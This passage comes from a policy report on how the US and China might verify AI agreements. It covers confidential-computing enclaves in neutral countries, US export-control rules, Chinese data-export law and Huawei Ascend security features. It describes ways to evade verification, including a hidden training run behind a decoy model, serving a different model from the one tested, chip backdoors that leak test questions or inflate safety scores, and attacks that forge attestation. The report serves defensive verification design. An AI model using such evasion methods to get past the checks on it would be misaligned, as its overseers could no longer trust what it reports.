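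Chips in separate buildings count together toward the threshold if the sites are "linked", meaning they share resources and workloads over a network as a single system. A second enclave in another country would count separately only if it worked on its own. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a Swiss university handed its H100s to an enclave and the enclave exceeded the threshold, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer. According to WilmerHale, whoever held the chips would then need a license, even if they had no part in importing them.

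License exceptions, including GOV, do not apply under section 744.24 unless BIS provides otherwise. But BIS reviews license applications case by case and does not presume denial. The only exemption for a particular use is for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts, and there is no equivalent for verification.

BIS released the rule on November 15 or 16 (its press release gives the 15th, but most law firms give the 16th). The rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS collects comments and decides whether to revise it. Morrison Foerster gives the comment deadline as January 19, 2027, while Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives January 18, which is a federal holiday. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud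 Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), dated December 3, describes the rule without mentioning any amendment.

### How much could an enclave do below the threshold?

An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of these chips stay below the 12,000,000 threshold and 758 exceed it. In standard eight-chip servers, the limit is 94 servers, or 752 chips. TechCrunch put the number at about 750 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

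A single server with eight H200s, enough to query a trillion-parameter model, would use about 1 percent of this allowance. Repeating 0.1 percent of the large training run in the earlier example would take 14,600 chip-days, or about 19 days on 757 H100s. The table gives the times for other shares, with and without the 13 to 24 percent slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for training in confidential mode.

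| Share of the run repeated | Chip-days | Days with 757 H100s | Days in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,460 | 1.9 | 2.2–2.4 |
| 0.1% | 14,600 | 19 | 22–24 |
| 1% | 146,000 | 193 | 218–239 |
| 3.2% (3,200 whole steps) | 468,000 | 618 | 699–767 |

TPP measures speed, and section 744.24 does not limit how long the chips may run. In a year, 757 H100s could repeat about 1.9 percent of a training run of this size, so the two sides could often stay below the threshold by accepting a slower check. Using Blackwell chips would not let them check more, because 333 B200s have about the same total TPP as 757 H100s. It would, however, give them encrypted NVLink and fewer servers to guard.

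The allowance may be larger than it looks because, on WilmerHale's reading, BIS counts only the computing power that the covered companies can access. Chips reserved for testing American models would not count, so a site could have 757 H100s for each side. However, the enclave would need a data center to itself. If it shared a data center that also rented accelerators to ByteDance, the rented chips would count toward the same total.

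BIS might also change the limit. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites among the key issues for industry comments. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a license as a low-volume order.

### An older rule may catch smaller enclaves

Staying below 758 chips may not be enough, because section 744.23(a)(3) also requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and the 12 million threshold does not apply to it. In the preamble to the Remote Access Rule, BIS maintains that this provision was never limited to shipments to Chinese buyers, although many companies had read it that way.

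According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies the license requirement when a Chinese entity buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end ...". A single server in Geneva that tested only one Chinese company's models could therefore need a license if BIS regarded the company as the remote end user.

In a mutual agreement, the enclave would test American models too. If each side got half of the computing power, the Chinese share would be exactly 50 percent, which is not "greater than 50" but leaves no margin. It is also unclear over what period BIS would measure the share, which would matter if the enclave tested Chinese models throughout March and American ones throughout April. Dividing the Chinese share among several companies might not help, because BIS might add their shares together. Admitting models from other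 countries would be a safer way to reduce the Chinese share.

There is also a good argument that the company that owns the model is not the user. The inspectors choose the tests, and the enclave runs only a program that both sides have approved. The company gets back one line of results and cannot use the machine for its own work. It gains nothing even when the enclave repeats part of a training run, because it already has the model. But the rule does not define "remote access", as WilmerHale points out, and the word "for" is broad enough to support the opposite reading.

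How the two governments share the costs could also matter. If China paid for half of the accelerators, BIS might consider it an indirect purchaser. The United States or the host country could instead buy the chips, while China pays for the building and the guards.

The review standard may also be stricter than under section 744.24. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS still presumes denial for direct sales to Chinese entities, except for a limited class of weaker chips destined for China or Macau. If BIS applied the same policy to remote users, H200s for testing Chinese models would be harder to license in Geneva than in Beijing. BIS probably did not intend this and could correct it with a sentence of guidance.

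Companies might challenge BIS's reading in court. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data center projects "contestable", and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the new rule. But a treaty body could hardly base its plans on a lawsuit, so it would do better to ask BIS for a license, or at least a written advisory opinion, before anyone bought chips.

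### Ministries, joint bodies and international agencies

Both provisions are aimed at Chinese companies, but an enclave's user might be a government or an international inspectorate. The Remote Access Rule's summary refers to "companies", while its description of section 744.24 refers to "an entity", which could include a ministry in Beijing. An exporter would therefore be unwise to assume that the rule covers only companies.

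A joint US–Chinese body based in Geneva would not be headquartered in China and would have no parent company. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads section 744.24 as extending to entities that people or organizations in China own or control. Holland & Knight also finds that the rule's instructions on checking customers seem to cover control as well as ownership. If China could veto the joint body's decisions, BIS might treat that as control.

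An agency with many member states, like the IAEA, would be in a stronger position because no one country controls it. It would still have to consider whom it was computing for, because suppliers must check whether their direct customer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or supplies models to that company. An inspectorate that only tests models and re-runs old training steps does none of these, at least in the ordinary meaning of the words.

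| User of the enclave | Section 744.23 (no threshold) | Section 744.24 (above 12 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI company | Applies if it buys the chips or uses more than half of the computing power | Applies |
| Chinese ministry | Probably the same | Probably applies |
| Joint body with its seat outside China | Unclear; depends on whether it acts for a Chinese entity | Unclear; Chinese control might be enough |
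| International agency with its seat outside China | Probably does not apply unless BIS regards the Chinese model owners as the users | The same |

### Choosing a host

The political case for a site abroad is that neither government would have to rely on the other's chips or inspectors on its own soil. An American president could agree to it without shipping accelerators to China. Chinese officials, who reportedly fear hidden vulnerabilities in American chips, could keep those chips away from Chinese networks. There is also a precedent for sending sensitive measurements to neutral ground, since the organization that prepares for the nuclear test ban treaty collects readings from monitoring stations around the world at its data center in Vienna. Earthquake readings are much less valuable than a frontier model, but the arrangement has lasted for decades among states that distrust each other.

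US rules make it easier to host the enclave in some countries than in others. Under the Remote Access Rule, exporters need a separate license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so an enclave in Singapore would need a license to take over H100s from a local data center. National Law Review reports that, when reviewing applications, BIS will consider US national security, the strength of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.

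This part of the rule requires no license if the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. An American company could therefore run an enclave in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company, but China would not regard the American company as neutral.

The hosts in this table are illustrations, and no government named in it is known to have offered a site.

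| Possible host | Does the destination itself require a US license? | In its favor | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No | Hosted US–China trade talks in Geneva in May 2025 | It adopted EU sanctions on Russia, so China may doubt its neutrality |
| Austria | No | Home of the IAEA | Member of the EU |
| Singapore | Yes, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US | Good relations with both countries | BIS regards it as a diversion risk |
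| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight | Experience with large AI data centers | American companies are partners in its largest AI project |

Malaysia has one unusual advantage for inspectors. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

Any host would be exposed to American pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The accelerators remain subject to US export law wherever they are, and BIS can tell a supplier by letter that a particular shipment needs a license. The US could therefore cut off spare parts and replacements for an enclave in Geneva, while China has no equivalent power over NVIDIA chips. China might reasonably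 ask for several years of spares to be on site before it sent any models there.

### Who controls the building?

If the enclave were on Chinese territory, China's models would stay in the country and only the American tests would travel. If it were abroad, both sides would have to send their secrets out of their own countries. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits fits on one hard drive, but the records for re-running its training are much larger. In the earlier example, the state of one block of layers at one step takes about 0.5 terabytes, so 3,200 samples would fill about 1.6 petabytes, or 54 drives of 30 terabytes each, excluding the data passed between blocks. Couriers could carry the drives in diplomatic bags, which the host country may not open or detain under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The encryption keys could travel separately.

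Encryption protects the drives in transit, but inside the building even confidential mode may not withstand a sophisticated physical attack on the machine. At home, a country can rely on its own guards to protect the machine, but in a third country the other side's intelligence service might get help from the host or a member of the host's staff.

The host could also seize the site. International organizations usually reduce this risk through a headquarters agreement, in which the host promises that its police and court officers will not enter the premises without consent. Austria made such a promise to the IAEA. But a determined government could still break the promise, and the host also controls the electricity, roads and network cables.

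The United States and China can limit what a host country would gain by raiding the enclave. If each held part of every decryption key, no one could read the stored files without both parts. Inspectors from each side could also have a switch to cut power to the accelerators, which would lose the contents of their memory soon afterwards. The enclave would delete the files after every test. A raid would then give the host mainly the accelerators, which countries such as Switzerland can buy anyway. Seizure by a host is therefore less worrying for Washington than seizure by China, though a raid during a test could still expose both sides' data.

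Both countries would need inspectors on site at all times, because a single unobserved night could be enough to modify a server. Chinese inspectors would probably want to choose some of the American-supplied servers at random and take them apart. This is expensive for eight accelerators, but the cost would grow slowly with the number of machines, because a building with 94 servers needs about as many guards as one with ten.

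### What may leave China?

Chinese law restricts exports of data and technology, and a model with its training records could count as both. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars Chinese organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without government approval. An inspectorate that could find a company in breach of an agreement might count as such a body.

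Companies must also pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before they send "important data" abroad. Important data is data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health, among other things. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have notified them or published a designation. They also need the assessment to send abroad personal information about more than a million people. Training text collected from the internet could easily include information about that many people, so re-running part of a training run abroad raises more legal problems than querying the finished model.

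Technology falls under a separate catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, and a company needs a license to transfer restricted technology abroad. In 2020 the Chinese government added speech synthesis, personalized recommendation and "AI interactive interface" technology to the restricted part, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The entry for interactive interfaces includes "interactive understanding", which could cover a chatbot. The entries do not mention model weights, and Chinese companies have published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and many other models, so Beijing evidently does not restrict them all. But it may well restrict the weights of an unreleased model that the United States wants to inspect.

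None of these laws would prevent the Chinese government from keeping an agreement, since its own agencies grant the approvals. But a company could not join a pilot on its own initiative, and slow approvals could delay every inspection. The Cyberspace Administration normally has 45 working days, about nine weeks, for an assessment, while the re-run would take 19 days. An approval can last three years, so the agreement could require China to approve all transfers to the enclave once, in advance.

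US law has become more permissive about American models. The Remote Access Rule removed entry 4E091, which controlled the weights of advanced models. The AI Diffusion Rule had introduced this control, but BIS never enforced it. American test questions might still contain controlled information about weapons, and a site outside China has a legal advantage in receiving them. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted to an approved standard from sender to recipient and the sender does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country or Russia. BIS would have to decide whether this still applies once the enclave decrypts the questions.

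The January 2026 limit on transferring weights trained on licensed American chips could affect an enclave abroad as much as one in China.

### What a site abroad cannot check

An enclave in Geneva cannot detect a training run for which the company never made a commitment. Suppose a Chinese company trains a harmless model on a tenth of its accelerators and a forbidden one on the rest. It makes honest commitments to the harmless run and sends only those records to Geneva. The enclave recomputes the commitments and repeats 3,200 samples of the training, and both match the records. The model also passes every test. These results are all correct, but the agreement has failed because the company trained the forbidden model undetected.

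The deception requires the company to train the decoy properly. But the decoy can be much smaller than the forbidden model, so training it may take little compute.

The company could also test one model and offer its customers another. If it publishes the weights, anyone can compute their fingerprint and compare it with the one from the enclave. If it only sells access to the model, inspectors could send the same questions to the public service and to the enclave and compare the answers. This is weaker evidence, because the company might recognize the inspectors' questions and send them to the tested model.

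Only network taps, power sensors and inspectors in China can close these gaps. If they work, the confidential-computing enclave can be anywhere. If China instead had to make its commitments through confidential computing, hosting an enclave in Geneva would not reduce the number of protected chips China needed at home.

To re-run work from Chinese chips, the enclave would also need Huawei Ascends alongside its NVIDIA servers. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei may have developed or made them with American technology. A neutral operator would therefore want written permission from the US government for the Chinese chips as well as the American ones.

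## Could Chinese accelerators offer equivalent protection?

Huawei says its Ascend accelerators can run models in a TEE, and its researchers have built a working prototype. Chinese accelerators with protection as good as Hopper's would matter most if China had to make its commitments through confidential computing, which would take far more protected chips than it is likely to get from NVIDIA. So far, outsiders can check much less about Ascend's protection than about Hopper's. American inspectors would also need permission from BIS to use the chips and would have to rely on a manufacturer subject to the laws of the government they were inspecting.

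### A design that trusts only the accelerator

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a confidential-computing design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which the company calls neural processing units (NPUs). Most of the researchers work at Huawei's research center in Zurich. *GUARDAIN*, a later version of the work, extends the design to training.

Ascend-CC assumes three parties who distrust one another: a company that owns a model, a customer who owns data, and a cloud provider who owns the machines. In an enclave, these would be the Prover, the Verifier and the neutral operator. All three trust only the NPU. The host's operating system, hypervisor, drivers and AI software may be hostile, and the host's CPU doesn't need a TEE. Hopper needs a CPU TEE, so an enclave of Hopper servers relies on two chip manufacturers, while an enclave using Ascend-CC would rely on one.

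A joint test would go through these steps:

1. The NPU records fingerprints of its firmware as it starts and signs them with a private key held in a security module on the chip. The model owner and the data owner check the signed record, and each agrees on a separate encryption key with the NPU.
2. Each owner encrypts its files, and the untrusted host copies them into the NPU's memory.
3. When the host orders the NPU to run the model, the NPU first removes the host's access to that memory. If this fails, the run stops.
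4. The NPU compares the tasks that the host has submitted with a signed list.
5. General-purpose cores on the NPU decrypt the model and the data and check that nobody has altered them.
6. The NPU runs the model and encrypts the output with the data owner's key. Only then does it let the host read that part of the memory.
7. The NPU overwrites the input with zeros. The model stays locked in memory until the session ends.

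Step 4, which the researchers call task attestation, checks the list of tasks the host gives the accelerator. The host breaks a model into a long series of small tasks, such as multiplying two matrices or copying a block of memory, and a malicious host could add one that copies the weights to a place it can read. The check exposes the extra task. It also shows the owners which operations the chip is about to perform, whereas NVIDIA's report covers only the accelerator's firmware, driver and settings and leaves the rest to the CPU.

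Only the data owner receives the output in step 6. In the earlier test between company A and inspector B, the program printed only a score, but here B would read every answer in full. The two sides would have to add the grading to the signed list of tasks. They would also have to check the model's code for bugs, because Dhar and colleagues don't cover the danger of a faulty operation copying part of the model into the output.

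They also exclude side channels, unintended signals such as power draw and timing that let an observer infer what a chip is doing. This is a serious gap for an enclave, since Gargiulo and Kulp could distinguish training from inference with a clamp around a power cable.

### What the prototype achieved

Dhar and colleagues built the design on an Ascend 910A, an early member of the family, by changing about 2,000 lines of its firmware, driver and other software. They did not have to change the hardware.

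| Workload on one Ascend 910A | Added time |
|---|---|
| Inference, GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), 50-token input | 16.03% |
| Inference, GPT-Neo, input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Inference, Llama3-ChatQA (8 billion parameters), input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| Training, NanoGPT (162 million parameters) | 0.16% |

The time needed to encrypt the input grows in proportion to its length, while the model's own computation grows faster, so the overhead almost disappears for large models and long inputs. The NPU also checks a whole list of tasks at once, which should avoid much of the per-command overhead that slows NVIDIA's chips in confidential mode. But these figures don't show that Ascend-CC is more efficient than Hopper, because the 910A is a slower chip and the model takes long enough on it to hide most of the extra work.

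Loading a model takes noticeably longer. Decryption on the 910A's general-purpose cores peaks at 6.1 gigabytes per second and falls to about 1.6 when the chunks of data don't fit in the cores' fast memory. Setting up the protection increased GPT-Neo's loading time by 50 to 71 percent, though this was only 0.17 seconds because the model is small.

The prototype's main limitation is that it can only protect a model that fits on one accelerator. A 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would need at least 32 of them. Several accelerators could each run a complete copy of a small model, but splitting a model across accelerators would require encrypting the data sent between them. The links between 910As carry 60 gigabytes per second, about ten times what the chip's cores can encrypt at most. Dhar and colleagues conclude that encrypting this traffic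 would require dedicated hardware, which they leave to future work.

*ASCEND-CC* does not say that Huawei planned to sell the design, and *GUARDAIN* was still a prototype on the same chip.

### What Huawei says Ascend can do

Huawei has since described something similar as part of its product line. Its security white paper (Huawei, 2025) presents an "NPU TEE" for Ascend that prevents the host from accessing the accelerator's private memory, which holds the model, the user's input, the intermediate results and the model's working memory of the conversation. The NPU clears this memory before switching to another user. A root of trust on the chip supports secure boot and signs a report on the chip's identity and state. According to Huawei, customers can use the system with common AI software such as PyTorch and vLLM without changing their models.

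It is unclear whether the NPU TEE was developed from Ascend-CC. Both draw the trust boundary around the NPU and treat the host as hostile. But the white paper attributes the isolation to a "TEE extension component" that connects the NPU to a trusted bus, while the Ascend-CC prototype implemented everything in modified firmware.

It is also unclear which customers can buy the NPU TEE. The white paper's description of it doesn't name an Ascend model that has it, and a notice at the front warns that some of the features described may not be included in a customer's purchase. The white paper is good evidence that Huawei has designed the feature and wants to offer it, but weaker evidence that a data center full of Ascend 910Cs has it today.

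Huawei also offers a lower-overhead protection called Privacy and Model Confidential Computing (PMCC). PMCC scrambles the weights, inputs and outputs in a way that still lets the accelerator calculate with them, rather than encrypting the model. The values needed to undo the scrambling stay in a secure area of one particular NPU, so a stolen copy of the model should be useless elsewhere. Huawei reports a slowdown of less than 1 percent when PMCC protects only the data and about 5 percent when it also protects the model. It is unclear whether scrambled weights would resist a foreign intelligence service. Standard encryption has withstood decades of public attempts to break it, and a state would want comparable evidence for PMCC before relying on it to protect a frontier model.

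### Protecting an ordinary accelerator from the CPU side

Huawei's CPUs are much better documented. Its Kunpeng servers run confidential virtual machines using either the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) of the British chip designer Arm or virtCCA, a version of CCA for existing chips. Huawei publishes a guide to setting up CCA on the new Kunpeng 950, which covers remote attestation and attaching accelerators to a confidential virtual machine. Kunpeng's change log shows regular updates since April 2025, and in March 2026 Huawei added a guide to using GPUs with confidential virtual machines.

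The method for attaching accelerators, Confidential Device Assignment (CoDA), works even if the accelerator has no confidential-computing features. The Kunpeng CPU lets only the confidential virtual machine exchange data with the device and blocks all other software on the host, including the administrator's. A Chinese server could therefore give an ordinary accelerator some of the protection that Hopper builds into the chip.

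CoDA has two weaknesses compared with Hopper. Since the accelerator does not have to encrypt or decrypt data, the data presumably cross the circuit board in readable form, and someone with a probe could copy them. The accelerator also does not have to authenticate itself, so the virtual machine might be connected to a substitute. Guards and tamper seals could address both problems in a neutral data center, which needs them anyway. CoDA would be much less useful at the Prover's own site, where the Prover's staff might be the ones probing the board.

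### Other Chinese vendors

Hygon, a Chinese company that started with technology licensed from the American chipmaker AMD, also sells CPUs with confidential computing. OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source community, lists Hygon's version, CSV, alongside those of Intel, AMD and Arm in its guide to confidential computing. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How HaiGuang CSV Powers Secure Confidential Containers in Longxi 8.4* describes how CSV runs programs in encrypted isolation and lets a remote party verify their state ("HaiGuang" is Hygon's Chinese name).

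Hygon's accelerator is the Deep-learning Computing Unit (DCU), which the company's annual report, *海光信息技术股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026), classes with general-purpose GPUs. In spring 2026 Hygon announced that its CPUs and DCUs support encryption, confidential computing and other protections, according to GMT8 Press' *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026). That statement covers both products together, so it does not establish that the DCU has its own TEE. Hygon may mean that a confidential virtual machine on its CPU can use a DCU.

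Alibaba owns a chip designer, T-Head, but the confidential accelerators that Alibaba Cloud rents out in Beijing are made by NVIDIA and paired with Intel CPUs. It is unclear what protection T-Head's own accelerators offer, or what protection is available from the Chinese companies Cambricon and Moore Threads. Chinese universities are also researching how to protect accelerators. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024), mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, designed a TEE for NPUs that share a chip with the CPU, as in a phone. Data center accelerators are harder to protect because they are separate chips with their own memory.

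| System | Type of chip | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Kunpeng with virtCCA or CCA | CPU | Product feature with public guides |
| Hygon CSV | CPU | Product feature with public guides |
| Huawei CoDA | CPU feature that shields an attached accelerator | Product feature with public guides |
| Huawei NPU TEE and PMCC | Accelerator | Described by Huawei; models and availability unclear |
| Hygon DCU | Accelerator | Announcement |
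| Ascend-CC | Accelerator | Research prototype |
| Feng and colleagues' design | NPU on the same chip as the CPU | Research design |

### How Ascend compares with Hopper

Huawei has the best-documented Chinese accelerator TEE. On paper, its NPU TEE resembles Hopper's confidential mode but differs mainly in how many chips can work together and how much an outsider can confirm.

| | Hopper | Ascend-CC prototype | Huawei's NPU TEE, as described |
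|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Private key fused into the chip; certificates lead to NVIDIA | Private key in a security module on the chip | Built into the chip |
| Memory protection | Firewall around a region of unencrypted memory | Removes the host's access before decrypting anything | Separate component isolates private memory |
| Link to the host | Encrypted | Encrypted | "Trusted" bus; extent of encryption unclear |
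| Several accelerators on one model | Up to eight, with unencrypted links between them | No | Unclear; Huawei lists confidential computing for whole clusters as future work |
| Checking from outside | Public tools, certificates and reference fingerprints | Part of the prototype | A signed report; unclear how a foreign inspector would check it |
| Scrutiny | Independent studies, and public cloud servers that anyone can test | Informal analysis by the designers | Certificates for the boot firmware and related software |

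The Ascend-CC prototype protects a model on only one accelerator, while Hopper can protect one across eight. It is unclear how many accelerators the NPU TEE can combine, but the white paper mentions a system for encrypting traffic between chips at full speed. If that system works with the NPU TEE, Ascend would offer encryption between chips, which Hopper omits to preserve performance.

The certificates come from Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories examine a product against a written set of security requirements. Huawei says that its boot firmware, the runtime firmware of its security module and the software of the server's management chip have passed at "EAL4/5+". The EAL scale runs from 1 to 7 and measures how thorough the examination was. An evaluation at this level is useful because every later proof depends on the boot firmware. But Huawei does not list the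 NPU TEE among the certified parts, so the certificates provide little evidence about whether the host can access a model in memory.

Public attestation tools would be easy for Huawei to provide and would make more difference than another certificate. Huawei would have to publish its root certificate, a list of revoked keys and the expected fingerprint for each firmware version, as NVIDIA does for Hopper.

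For recording work at the Prover's site, Baker and colleagues ask mainly for secure boot and a private key that the Prover cannot read. Huawei documents Ascend's secure boot in more detail than its NPU TEE, and secure boot is the part that has certificates. Ascends may therefore be technically close to what the Prover's site requires. However, an American Verifier would have to believe that China could not obtain the private key from Huawei.

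### Chinese standards

China has written standards for confidential computing, which could give the two sides a common vocabulary. The national standard GB/T 41388-2022 covers TEEs. A newer standard, T/GCC 1005—2025, appears on China's platform for standards issued by industry associations, the 全国团体标准信息平台 (2025). The newer standard defines a confidential virtual machine as one that protects data and programs while they run, and it prohibits the hypervisor and the host's operating system from affecting the code and data in the machine's image. Its list of abbreviations includes GPUs and NPUs as well as CPUs.

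The Chinese definitions mostly match Western ones. However, the Chinese definition of a TEE, which T/GCC 1005 takes from the national standard, requires hardware isolation and secure boot but does not mention attestation, which the Confidential Computing Consortium includes in its definition. T/GCC 1005 lists "trusted reporting" among the functions of a hardware root of trust, so a Chinese system built to T/GCC 1005 would probably have the means to attest. An agreement should still explicitly require attestation, because an isolated chip that can't prove its state to a foreign party is useless for verification.

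Chinese systems also use China's own encryption algorithms, known by the prefix SM, and the Kunpeng 950 has circuits to speed them up. The algorithms' specifications are public, so American inspectors could write their own software to check signatures made with these algorithms.

### The US warning about Ascend chips

An American who runs a verification test on an Ascend chip could be breaking US law. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, transport, finance, use or service an item they know is connected with a violation of the regulations. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (May 13, 2025) applies this to Chinese chips that meet the thresholds of entry 3A090. Its non-exhaustive list of these chips includes the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

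The supposed violation happened when the chips were made. BIS presumes that Chinese designers used American software, or that the factory used equipment derived from American technology. Either would bring the chips under the EAR, so the designer would have needed a license to send its files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to deliver the chips. BIS sees a "high probability" that the companies needed a license, and presumes a violation unless they had one.

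That phrase matters legally because the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a company that has read the guidance can hardly claim it didn't know. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concludes that the guidance effectively requires a license for any use of these chips. BIS itself is slightly more cautious, saying in the guidance that using them "risks violating" export controls. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on application of general prohibition 10* showed no amendment as of May 2026.

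A neutral operator would also be exposed to US penalties. BIS addressed the warning to people and companies both in the United States and abroad (Lichtenbaum, 2025, *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*). The penalties include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. An enclave operator in Geneva that lost its export privileges could lose its NVIDIA chips as well.

How the guidance affects an inspector depends on what the inspector does:

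- **Taking a chip apart.** BIS says it will not pursue anyone who obtains one of these chips solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing, to determine what an individual chip can do. A laboratory could therefore examine an Ascend's security features. Buying dozens for a statistical sample might go beyond what BIS had in mind.
- **Running tests in an enclave.** This is plainly use, and the operator would also be storing the chips. Both would need authorization.
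- **Watching a Chinese company use its own Ascends.** Reading a meter on the building's power supply is not use in any ordinary sense. Attaching a sensor or a seal to a server might count as servicing it, and asking a chip for an attestation report might count as using it.

BIS can remove the risk. Someone who wants to use such a chip is supposed to ask the supplier whether BIS authorized its production, and for an Ascend the answer is almost certainly no. According to Mondaq, the user can then apply to BIS for permission under section 764.5(g) of the EAR. BIS could grant one permission covering all the inspectors, the operator and a list of chips, and the two governments could make that permission a condition of the agreement. The politics would be harder, because the US government would be approving the use of chips that it believes Huawei obtained illegally.

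BIS's presumption does not cover slower Chinese accelerators that fall below the 3A090 thresholds. General Prohibition 10 would still apply if an inspector knew of a violation in a particular case.

### Can an American inspector check a Chinese chip?

If Huawei kept copies of its chips' private keys, or the Chinese government ordered it to, China could forge flawless attestation reports for work that no Ascend chip had done. Chinese officials have a similar worry about NVIDIA. In a commercial cloud, the manufacturer has little reason to help the operator cheat its customers, but when China is the Prover, it has legal power over Huawei. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification that relies on the chips themselves.

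The chip could also contain a backdoor, a hidden function that lets someone who knows about it bypass the protections. In an enclave, the backdoor might store the secret American questions for China to retrieve later, or raise a model's safety score. At the Prover's own site, it might leave a forbidden training run out of the log.

The most direct way to look for a backdoor is to remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph them and compare the result with the design. Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scanned layout matches the code in which engineers specified the chip as an unsolved research problem. Huawei would have to show that code to examiners working for the United States, which has restricted the company's access to chip technology since 2019. A match would prove only that the factory built what Huawei designed, so examiners would still have to search the design, which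 describes billions of transistors, for a backdoor.

Because scanning destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample and must infer the state of the rest. That inference would be more reliable if they chose all the chips, both those to scan and those to use, at random from Huawei's ordinary commercial stock. If China had altered 10 percent of that stock, the sampling formula given earlier implies that a sample of 29 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including an altered one, while a server with eight randomly chosen chips would have a 57 percent chance. If China had altered only 1 percent, inspectors would need to scan 299 chips for the same 95 percent chance, but the server would have only an 8 percent chance of containing an altered chip. China would therefore risk exposure considerably for an uncertain gain. Random selection would not protect against a backdoor in every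 Ascend, however, because every sample would contain it and detection would depend on whether the examiners recognized it.

Inspectors could also do a trial run beforehand, running a published model such as DeepSeek-R1 on both Ascends and NVIDIA chips and comparing the scores. The scores should be close, even though rounding makes the individual calculations differ. This would catch a crude falsification, but not a backdoor that stayed inactive until it received a signal hidden in the Prover's files.

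For an enclave, it may be easier to treat the chips as hostile and contain them. A backdoor in an Ascend chip would still have to get the test questions out of the building. China gains little from the backdoor if the room has no network connection, both sides inspect the single line of results, and the chips never leave except as scrap. The room would also need shielding and filtered power to block signals sent through the air and the electricity supply. Containment protects the questions but does not show that the score is right, so inspectors would still need to repeat some tests on hardware they trusted more. China would have to agree to load its model on that hardware.

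Containment can't make the logs of an Ascend at the Prover's site reliable, so network taps and power sensors would have to supply the evidence. A TEE on the Ascends would still help China protect its own models from the operator of a neutral site.

As a longer-term option, Baker and colleagues propose open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, which experts from any country could examine and chipmakers could build into their accelerators. If Huawei adopted such a design, American examiners could compare the security circuits in a scanned chip with the open design. They would still have to rule out hidden connections from the rest of the processor. Ascend chips already in Chinese data centers could not be converted to the new design.

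## Would China and the United States trust the chips if they were available?

China and the United States might trust confidential-computing accelerators in a building that both of them guard, but probably not in a data center that one of them controls. A license makes a chip legal to own, but it does not show that the chip's attestation reports are accurate. Beijing suspects that NVIDIA's chips contain functions that serve Washington, and Washington would have to worry that Chinese engineers could tamper with a chip in their own laboratory.

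### When the operator is a state

In ordinary cloud use, the customer distrusts the operator, but the operator has a business to protect and usually lacks the means to attack its own processors. A government that runs a data center has laboratories and legal power over the staff, and it can study one chip for years. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider having states test each other's models using NVIDIA's confidential computing. They expected minimal versions of this to be available soon, but warned that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

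NVIDIA does not claim that Hopper can withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which Nertney puts outside its design. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the H100 has passed FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption hardware, at Level 2 of four. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible traces, but only Levels 3 and 4 require hardware to detect an intrusion and erase its keys.

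In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with current Intel and AMD processors. They extracted secret keys from both companies' TEEs, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. Someone with an attestation key can falsely certify that a program is running under protection. The researchers needed physical access to the server, control of its system software and under $1,000 of equipment.

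TEE.fail showed that forged CPU evidence could make an unprotected AI job look protected, because Hopper relies on the host CPU for evidence about the program. It did not extract a key from an NVIDIA accelerator. Two other attacks published that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, also used physical access to defeat TEEs on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail.

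That answer is defensible for a cloud company that locks its doors and vets its staff. In a treaty, the locks and guards become part of the security design, and a state could spend far more than $1,000 on an attack.

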